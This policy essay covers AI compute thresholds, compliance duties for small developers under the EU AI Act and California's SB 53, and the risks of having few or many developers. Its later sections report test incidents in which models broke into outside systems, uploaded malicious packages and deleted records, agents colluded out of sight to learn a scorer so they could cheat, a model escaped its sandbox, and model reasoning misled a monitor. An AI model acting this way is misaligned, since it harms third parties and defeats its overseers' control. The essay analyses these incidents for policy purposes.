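Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how quickly the number of models above a given compute threshold will grow. The researchers first estimated the compute used in each future year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length. They then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010, and randomly sampled each year's models from that distribution. The median scenario extends past trends, with the compute of the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year and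 the number of notable models growing 18 per cent a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once the clusters already under construction are finished. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and fund a $1 trillion cluster by 2030.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
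| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Every model in the table is also above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's upper threshold, so the figures are minimums for that threshold. Far more models are above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that had probably passed it by May 2025, and only 156 of them were prominent enough for the dataset behind the projections. The projections also leave out fine-tuned versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model.

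Even if the projections are too high by half, the EU's evaluators will be busy. Their unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

If chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, the cost of a training run that reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold would fall to between $4 million and $17 million in three years. The threshold would then catch companies of about Arcee's present size, even if they were no closer to the frontier than they are today.

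### Whether the Commission has moved the line

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires it to do so by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

In February 2026 an internal list of the Commission's priorities leaked to the regulatory news service MLex. The priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models was postponed (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens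 of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to a change.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold seems not to have changed since. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 mainly postponed rules for high-risk systems and left the existing duties for general-purpose models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes discussions of cyber risk, weapons and loss of control but mentions no change to the threshold.

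### A first filter, or the wrong measure

Critics sometimes overstate what defenders of compute thresholds claim for them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and updating them regularly. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor commissioned, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They want lawmakers to be able to replace compute as the measure, as well as change the number.

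Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, which is one objection to compute thresholds. The law journal article cites research that found the gains for language models equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, what took 10^25 FLOP in early 2023 would take about 3 × 10^23 by the end of 2026, which is less than Tilde used for TildeOpen. Estimates of the pace range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so the figure could be anywhere from about 2 × 10^22 to 10^24. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, came within a point of models with up to 1.7 trillion parameters on one index, yet its pre-training alone would have reached the EU's upper threshold only with about 62 trillion tokens.

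The EU's cumulative count includes reinforcement learning, but this stage can take little compute for the capability it adds. DeepSeek put the cost of the reinforcement learning behind R1 at $294,000. With the utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for this stage, that buys between 2 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, at most about 1.4 per cent of the 10^25 threshold. A firm that gave the same training to a base model of 10^24 FLOP would also stay below the one-third rule's limit of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, even if it had turned an ordinary model into a strong reasoner. The Commission expects the rule to catch more firms as modifications grow, and Anysphere's work supports that. If Kimi K2.5 was pre-trained on as many tokens as Trinity Large, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the training that Anysphere added for Composer 2.5 could come to nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by itself.

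Developers can also use the compute after training. A model can solve harder problems with the same weights if it makes many attempts or works at greater length. Ansari's survey finds that existing thresholds do not count this compute. It also describes how developers can stay under a limit by reusing parts of existing models or by enlarging a smaller one. Distillation has a similar effect, because the firm does not have to do the stronger model's training run itself.

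Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first check, and the evidence supports no more than that. Nobody has yet reached the frontier with tiny amounts of compute, so a very large training run is still a good reason to examine a model. There is much less reason to ignore a model because its training run was small, and that reason gets weaker every year.

### Raising the line, indexing it or testing models

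People disagree about where to set the compute threshold partly because they disagree about its purpose. A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models has to rise as those models use more compute, while one meant to catch models capable of a particular kind of harm has to fall as training methods improve. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, set out both possibilities after DeepSeek showed how cheaply a strong model could be trained. Raising the threshold would fit the EU's wish to cut red tape, while lowering it would account for other developers copying DeepSeek's savings.

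The Act's wording supports raising the threshold, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A threshold of 10^26 would match California's and free EUROPA, and probably Arcee's next model, from the heavier duties. But frontier compute is growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would offset only about 17 months of growth. A capable model that an efficient laboratory trained below the new threshold would also escape those duties unless the Commission designated it, and the Commission has postponed the criteria for doing so.

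Indexing the threshold to the largest known training run would avoid the repeated revisions. The Commission could set it at a tenth of that run, for instance. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would exceed this indexed threshold, whereas 235 would by then have passed a fixed 10^26. Under the indexed threshold, the conservative scenario gives 3 models and the aggressive one 56. A developer on a fixed budget would never cross it, and if the threshold only moved up, a run planned below it would stay below it. Developers keep the size of their largest runs secret, but the Commission gets the figures it needs from the notifications. SB 53 has a slower process for the same purpose, in which a state department recommends updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

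The weakness of an indexed threshold is that it lets the models below it grow more capable each year. But lowering the threshold as training methods improve would be worse for smaller developers. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP in early 2023 and fell in this way would by now cover TildeOpen, a little-used base model.

Capability tests can find a dangerous skill however little compute went into the model, so they can catch models that a compute threshold misses. But they make it more expensive for a small firm to find out whether the rules apply. The firm can calculate its FLOP count with one multiplication, while a serious test of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks requires specialists and secure facilities. Requiring every developer to run such tests would most burden the firms least likely to have built anything dangerous.

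A narrower version would be cheaper for small developers. Regulators could keep a compute threshold that moves with the frontier, and test a few models below it themselves when benchmark scores or wide use suggest that compute understates their ability. The AI Act already allows this through designation. Small developers would have no costs until the Commission designated one of their models, but they would have less certainty because they could not calculate in advance whether it would do so. The Commission would also have to publish its criteria and find staff to do the testing.

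## Lighter duties for smaller developers

Laws can assign duties based on the computing power used to train a model or the size of the company that develops it. EU law relies mainly on computing power, so a start-up and a multinational that train similar models have nearly the same duties. California uses both measures and exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its most demanding rules. How much relief a small developer gets therefore depends on where it sells, and much of the relief that governments advertise for small firms does not apply to model developers.

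### What every model developer owes in the EU

The European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act sets out four duties in *Article 53* for anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market:

- Keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
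- Adopt a copyright policy, which includes detecting and respecting notices from rights holders who do not want their works mined for data.
- Publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The open-source exemption removes the first two duties but not the copyright policy or the training summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Some open-weight models will probably not qualify because their licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

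Documentation is lighter for smaller, lower-risk models. *Annex XI* of the Act requires the contents it lists "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Company size appears only in the Act's introductory recitals, where Recital 109 calls for simplified compliance for SMEs at no excessive cost. Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law but do not create exemptions, and Article 53 itself has no SME clause.

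Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. According to the European Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers of general-purpose models. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies, which is harder for a firm without a legal department.

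### Relief that stops at high-risk systems

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment extends several SME measures to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME definition. According to its recitals, these companies grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but face similar administrative burdens. ACT, a trade body for small technology firms, welcomes the change in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) and gives the limits as 750 employees and €150 million in turnover.

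Most of these measures concern high-risk AI systems, meaning products used in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and medical devices. The amendment did not change the duties of general-purpose model developers, which still apply as planned, as the National Law Review noted in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The table shows which forms of relief a model developer can use.

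| Relief | Who gets it | Does it cover models? |
|---|---|---|
| Short form for technical documentation | SMEs and small mid-caps | No, only high-risk systems |
| Quality management scaled to company size | SMEs and small mid-caps | No, only high-risk systems |
| Priority access to the AI Office's sandbox, for supervised testing before release | SMEs and small mid-caps | Only indirectly, through products built on the developer's own model |
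| Lower ceiling on fines | SMEs and small mid-caps | No, only products |
| Exemption from documentation duties | Open-source developers of any size | Yes, below the systemic-risk level |
| Less detailed reports and simpler management structure | SMEs and small mid-caps that sign the Code | Yes, but only for systemic-risk models |

A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on its own model can therefore use the short form for the tool but not for the model.

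The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* in the Commission's text of the Act. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. For a firm with a turnover of €10 million, that is a year and a half of sales. If the Act used the lower of the two figures, as it does when SMEs and small mid-caps break the rules on AI systems, the maximum for this firm would be €300,000.

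The amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the same office can now apply both ceilings to one company. A small developer benefits from dealing with one regulator instead of several national ones, but a fine for its model would still follow the higher ceiling, while a fine for its product would follow the lower one. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so a small firm is unlikely to pay the maximum. Even so, investors and lenders may take into account the maximum, which would consume most of a $20 million training budget.

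### The systemic-risk duties and their small discounts

Developers have considerably more work to do when a model exceeds the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how they can meet the AI Act's duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, and signing it is voluntary.

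The developer first writes a framework that defines levels of risk, measured mainly by what the model can do, and the safeguards each level requires. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model exceeds the threshold and complete the framework within four weeks of that notification, so it has at most six weeks. Arcee's pre-training run for Trinity Large took 33 days. At that pace, a firm could finish its main run before its framework was due.

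Before release, the developer identifies possible risks, tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report with the test results, random samples of the model's answers and its reasons for releasing the model. The developer must usually update the report for its most capable model every six months.

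After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also report serious incidents. Regardless of company size, the deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

SMEs and small mid-caps get three kinds of relief. They can put less detail in the Model Report, to the extent that their size and capacity require. They can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring and finding outside evaluators, though the office does not have to provide it. They can also use a simpler management structure. A large developer would normally have a board committee to oversee risk, a risk executive who does not also run research or products, and an internal audit function. A small one can name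 one board member and one executive to handle risk, and have the board review the arrangements periodically. That executive can apparently also be the head of research, which is realistic for a firm of 30 people but removes an internal check on the person who most wants to release the model.

These concessions reduce paperwork but leave the testing requirements in place. Commenting on a 2025 draft of the Code, ACT complained that it mentioned flexibility for SMEs only in general terms, offered no templates or streamlined requirements, and effectively held them to the same standards as major developers. The final text has specific provisions for SMEs, but the criticism still largely applies to the most technical and probably most expensive work.

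Smaller developers may gain more from provisions that do not mention size. A model is exempt from all the Code's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal it. Many developers of weaker models are therefore exempt from this part of the Code because strong Chinese open-weight models are available. A developer that publishes its own weights needs to protect them only until publication. The Code also does not require outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, but the developer has to justify the comparison.

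### California's $500 million limit

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to *More on SB 53*, an essay published in the newsletter Out of Control shortly before the bill passed, developers above the revenue limit must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

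Developers below the limit are exempt from the most prescriptive duties, but most of the whistleblower protections still apply to them. An employee who has reported a risk and then faces dismissal can ask a court to stop it by showing "reasonable cause", and the order stays in force while the company appeals. The essay, which is critical of the bill, warns that staff could use this to block ordinary layoffs. That would hurt a 30-person company more than a large one, because one disputed job is a bigger share of its payroll. The legislature evidently also wanted staff at small laboratories to be able to raise concerns, since they may be the only people outside management who know about a problem.

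The limit counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, according to a business-data organisation that the essay cites. Any of them, such as a hospital group or a bank, would have the full duties if it trained a frontier model itself. The essay argues that such a company could avoid those duties by licensing a model and fine-tuning it. A commenter disputed this, noting that the bill counts the compute of "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning. If the commenter is right, a large company could cross the 10^26 threshold with very little computing of its own.

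Other American measures also focus on large developers. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described bills in New York and Illinois that would have required frontier companies to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits. New York has since passed its RAISE Act. The White House Accord, a set of commitments that leading AI companies made in 2026, covers even fewer firms. Its December deadlines apply to six large companies, so they create no new duties for a start-up, whatever models it trains.

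### What compliance might cost

Good figures for what these duties cost a small model developer are hard to find. The German AI Association (2026) cites a Commission projection that simplification will save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The association gives no method for this total and no separate figure for model developers, who gain little from the amendment, so nobody can derive a cost per firm from it.

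A rough calculation can show how the burden changes with the size of the project. Suppose that meeting the systemic-risk duties takes five specialists for a year, at $250,000 each including overheads. A firm that had to build its own tests for biological or cyber risks might need many more. The table compares the resulting $1.25 million with three budgets. It also shows a lighter case, in which documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary take one specialist six months.

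| Budget | Light duties ($125,000) | Systemic-risk duties ($1.25 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million (Arcee's four models) | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| $120 million (cheapest estimate for a 10^26 FLOP run) | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| $560 million (highest estimate for the same run) | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The duties are most burdensome for a firm that has only just crossed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Arcee's $20 million budget could pay for a training run of that size at favourable prices. Five specialists hired to meet the duties would take 6 per cent of that budget and make up a sixth of a 30-person staff. However, most developers with such budgets fall below the threshold and have only the light duties.

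Some compliance work costs less than it seems. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so the extra cost is mainly in preparing it for others. Incident reporting costs a developer little until an incident occurs, although the developer still needs a way to learn of incidents. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a government could waive some mandatory incident reports for companies that test their models thoroughly before release and publish a summary.

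### Revenue limits against compute limits

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue for measuring companies instead of models. Otherwise, they argue, start-ups would have to divert money from building products to lawyers and audits, and the market would become more concentrated. They wrote the paper for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups.

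Much of their argument is about why other limits fail. A limit based on training costs, like the $100 million in California's vetoed SB 1047, requires someone to decide whose costs count, because one company may pre-train a model, another fine-tune it and another apply reinforcement learning. Their example is a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from DeepSeek's own system. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that the research and development behind it at the two companies cost close to $1 billion. They also estimate that up to 90 per cent of development costs come before the final run, which fits Denain and Wu's findings. They add that compute limits go out of date. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed government approval for models above one billion parameters, and within two years that threshold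 would have covered most commercial models.

Revenue avoids these problems. Accountants already measure it, outsiders can often check it, and a company knows last year's figure before it starts training. A company with high revenue can also usually afford lawyers.

The right level for the limit is harder to settle. Appenzeller and Perault think the $5 million limit in a Colorado proposal is too low because it would cover many start-ups, and they mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion more favourably. The Texas limit would have exempted two of the leading developers along with the start-ups, since OpenAI and Anthropic earned far less than $100 billion a year at the time.

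The claim that revenue reflects how people use a model is weak for open-weight developers. Millions of people can use a downloaded model without paying its developer, and the OpenRouter figures suggest that heavy use of an open model does not necessarily bring in much money.

*More on SB 53* sets out the standard economic objections to a revenue limit. Such a limit distorts competition by imposing different costs on companies that do the same thing. It can discourage companies just below it from growing, and the essay cites France, where companies take on extra obligations at 50 employees. A large company can also outsource the regulated work to a small, exempt one. Under SB 53, for example, it could license a model from a start-up that has no duty to publish a risk framework.

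The cliff at $500 million is probably the least serious of these problems. If compliance costs $1.25 million, a company that crosses the line pays 0.25 per cent of its revenue. Few companies would turn down customers to avoid that, although a much more expensive rule at the same threshold could change their behaviour. The outsourcing problem does not depend on expensive compliance, because a large buyer might also want fewer public documents about the model's risks.

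Bommasani and colleagues object to basing duties on a developer's size because small organisations can build influential and potentially dangerous models, as DeepSeek has shown. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by ordinary measures such as headcount. A company-wide limit can also catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues accept size limits where the aim is to help start-ups. To prevent misuse, they favour limits based on tests of a model's dangerous abilities, and to prevent widespread disruption, limits based on how many people and businesses depend on it. The EU can already consider how many businesses use a model when it decides whether to designate it as a systemic risk, as the Act's criteria include having at least 10,000 registered business users.

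### A 30-person firm with a 10^26 FLOP model

These arguments conflict most clearly over a firm with 30 staff, little revenue and a very large model. Its final training run alone would have cost at least $120 million, yet the firm could still count as an SME in the EU. The table compares its duties with those of two other developers, assuming that all three sell in both the EU and California.

| Duty | Open-source model of Trinity Large's size, 30 staff | 10^26 FLOP model, 30 staff | 10^26 FLOP model, revenue of $10 billion |
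|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU evaluation and incident reporting | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU Model Report under the Code | No | Yes, with less detail | Yes |
| Maximum EU fine on a model developer | €15 million | €15 million | 3% of turnover |
| SB 53 risk framework | No | No | Yes |

Appenzeller and Perault's approach would exempt the 30-person firm, but their reason for an exemption is weakest in this case. The firm has no legal department, but it has raised at least $120 million, and five compliance specialists would add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of its training run, so an exemption is unlikely to determine whether it can compete. An exemption matters more to a firm training at 10^25 FLOP, which SB 53's compute threshold already excludes.

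The economists' objection also applies to the exemption, since the larger company has to publish a risk framework for a model that may be no more capable than the smaller company's. The difference in cost is small. The bigger difference is that buyers and outside researchers can examine the larger company's account of its risks but not the smaller company's.

On Bommasani and colleagues' view, the firm's model should get the same scrutiny as a similar model from a large company. *More on SB 53* argues that a model of this size "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". California's legislature partly accepted this point, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

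The EU's approach handles this firm better than California's because it still requires the model to be tested and reduces only the reporting and management requirements. Its weakness is that it doesn't guarantee help with the testing. A small team may lack the expertise to check whether its model could assist with a biological weapon, and under the Code the AI Office may support it but does not have to. Governments could pay for these tests or run them themselves, which would spare small developers the cost and still produce the information. Few firms would need this at first, since a 10^26 FLOP run is still beyond most smaller developers. The EU could also apply its "whichever is lower" rule to fines on small model developers, which would limit what they could owe without removing any safety duty.

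## Safety with few developers and with many

Exempting smaller developers from safety duties is reasonable if their models add little danger, but people disagree about how much they add. Some think each new developer is another chance for something to go wrong. Others think having only a handful of developers is more dangerous, because a few companies would hold too much power and their mistakes would affect everyone at once.

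### How risk grows with the number of developers

Suppose that each developer has a probability p of causing a serious accident in a given year, such as releasing a model that criminals use to shut down hospitals. The chance that one developer avoids an accident is 1 − p. If accidents at different developers are independent, the chance that all n of them avoid one is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one accident is

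1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of developers | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

Nobody has measured p for AI developers, so the table shows only how quickly the total risk grows. While the total is small, it rises almost in proportion to the number of developers. If there were five developers with a risk of 1 per cent each and the number grew to 20, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.25 per cent to keep the total the same.

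A small firm may well have a higher p than a large one. A team like Arcee's, with 13 people working on its models, can hardly spare anyone to test for dangerous abilities.

Competition also leaves less time for testing. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A month later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on government tests of hacking ability. Two more weeks of testing would have cut Z.ai's time in the lead by about half, and each additional competitor shortens such leads.

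A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The least cautious developer therefore decides what everyone can download. If ten developers have the same dangerous capability and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its weights private, the chance that at least one publishes them is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8^10).

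### Unequal and shared risks

Real developers differ in risk, and their risks are not independent. Most of the firms that win public computing time train models much weaker than those anyone can already download, so their errors do less harm. Suppose five leading developers each have a risk of 1 per cent and 20 smaller ones each have a risk of 0.1 per cent. The smaller firms then raise the total only from 4.9 to 6.8 per cent. If each smaller firm had a risk of 3 per cent because it tested less, the total would be 48 per cent. Much of the disagreement about new entrants is about whether the true total is closer to 6.8 or 48 per cent.

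Accidents can also share a cause, such as a flaw in a testing tool that many developers use. Let c be the chance that a shared cause leads to accidents at all n developers at once, and q the chance that a developer has an accident on its own. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n. If each developer's total risk is still 1 per cent but half of it is shared, the chance of at least one accident among 20 developers falls from 18 to 10 per cent. But there is also a 0.5 per cent chance each year that all 20 have accidents together, which practically never happens when accidents are independent.

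### Whether large laboratories are more careful

Some evidence on both points comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Most of these tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find secret text on a target machine in a fictional network.

Anthropic found four such incidents. In each, the model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and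 deleted records.

One outside firm, Irregular, had built all the tests. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular described Meta's incident as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a case from another Irregular test. Problems at a single supplier led to break-ins by models from three of the largest developers, which is strong evidence that developers' failures are not independent. Smaller developers would also be exposed to this kind of failure, because they are more likely to buy tests than to build them, and few firms sell tests of this kind.

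The most elaborate incident did not involve Irregular. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them set up a message board inside a tool for installing software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the July attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had obtained each flag honestly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, and the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

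Size did not prevent these incidents. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its first search for incidents also missed one from January 2026, which it found only in August. But money and staff helped a great deal afterwards. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, and both companies gave METR access to their records. A 30-person firm could not have searched on that scale and might never have learned that its model had broken into anything. Counts of known incidents are therefore biased against large developers, which are better able to find their own.

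Large developers also run far more tests. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that did 500 runs would have a 2 per cent chance of at least one break-in, and one that did 50,000 would have an 88 per cent chance. These figures are rough, because four of the six runs repeated the same exercise and attacked the same target. A weaker model would also fail at more of the break-ins it tried. Still, the figures suggest that n in the formula should count risky runs by capable models, and a small firm does few such runs.

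A model from outside the leading laboratories did something similar, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. The American firm Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3 in an environment that blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones. The model found this gap, went to the code-sharing site GitHub and copied the test's published solutions, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. Anthropic and OpenAI could retrain or restrict the models in their incidents, but Kimi K3 was already public.

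Government testing has also produced an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a UK AISI test that deliberately gave it access. Both UK AISI and Anthropic had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for their tests, as testers usually do to measure a model's full ability. These incidents are therefore better evidence of the danger of testing capable models than of the danger to ordinary users.

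### What is dangerous about having few developers

The opposing argument begins with the risk of depending on a few developers. If most banks, hospitals and ministries run on three companies' models, a flaw in one company's training affects a large share of them at once. Such a flaw can also spread between a company's models. In its account of its incidents, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified finishing the task, and that earlier models had shown milder forms of this. The flaw would also have hidden the Mythos 5 incident from one kind of monitor, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. A monitor from a different developer might have different blind spots, but customers have that option only if there are several good developers.

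A second concern is the power that a few developers would hold. The company with the strongest model decides who may use it. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and those left out had to defend their networks without it. Governments can also use a small number of companies to exert pressure, as Europeans noticed when the United States temporarily cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. The companies can also use their models themselves on a large scale. According to METR's investigation, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments. If models come to do most programming and research, whoever controls that many agents could gain an advantage over competitors, and perhaps over governments, that normal market rules don't correct. When there are few developers, only a few people have to agree to misuse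 that power.

Concentration also makes the companies' claims hard to check. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in the industry about training data, security practices and testing before release. They recommend publishing safety information, giving legal protection to outside researchers who test models, and protecting whistleblowers. Open weights help because researchers can study a model's internals without its developer's permission. UK AISI uses open-weight models for some of its research on transparency.

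Wider access can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the OpenAI break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

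Leading companies' requests for rules also deserve some suspicion when the rules would restrict their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider limiting the release of open models trained without permission on the outputs of other companies' models. Their safety argument may be right, but they would also gain commercially if the government agreed.

Most new entrants do not reduce concentration, which is the weak point in the case against it. A company such as Tilde gives Latvian customers an alternative but does not reduce the power of OpenAI or Google. Only a developer with a model close to the frontier can do that, and if it publishes the model's weights, it spreads dangerous capabilities along with power. Moonshot is the clearest example, because its Kimi models reduce American companies' hold on the market and also help hackers.

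### What smaller developers report about safety

Smaller developers' technical reports are mostly about performance. Sirovatka and colleagues introduce their report on Arcee's Trinity Large as an account of the model's architecture, training and post-training, with results on standard benchmarks. Arcee's clarity about data and licences protects its customers but does little for people whom users might harm. Much stronger open-weight models were already available, so Arcee's lack of emphasis on misuse probably made little practical difference. Tilde released its base model without safety training, but Textgain kept its hate-speech model private, which shows that a small firm can take precautions that reduce its publicity.

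Z.ai is a harder case, because its models are close to the frontier. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, far below the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53, but investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026. CAISI found that the company had reported no test results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Z.ai also did not publish a safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web.

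In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked for a working attack on a web browser component and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

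GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its own users. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that the model carries them out. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones. Commercial pressure may explain why a company does better at preventing hijacking than at refusals, since customers pay for protection from hijacking, while refusals mostly protect people who are not customers.

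Refusals matter less for open-weight models than these tests suggest, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. It also published its report three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, too late to change that release.

Z.ai has become more cautious since then. In August 2026 it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because of how well the model could find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users, a restriction it can enforce on its own service but not on downloaded copies. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such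 a delay.

Large companies' safeguards have failed too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies can repair their models after such a discovery. The comparison between Z.ai and Anthropic therefore shows a gap in caution between those two companies, but it is weak evidence about small developers in general, because governments and outside testers mainly examine the strongest models.

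### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

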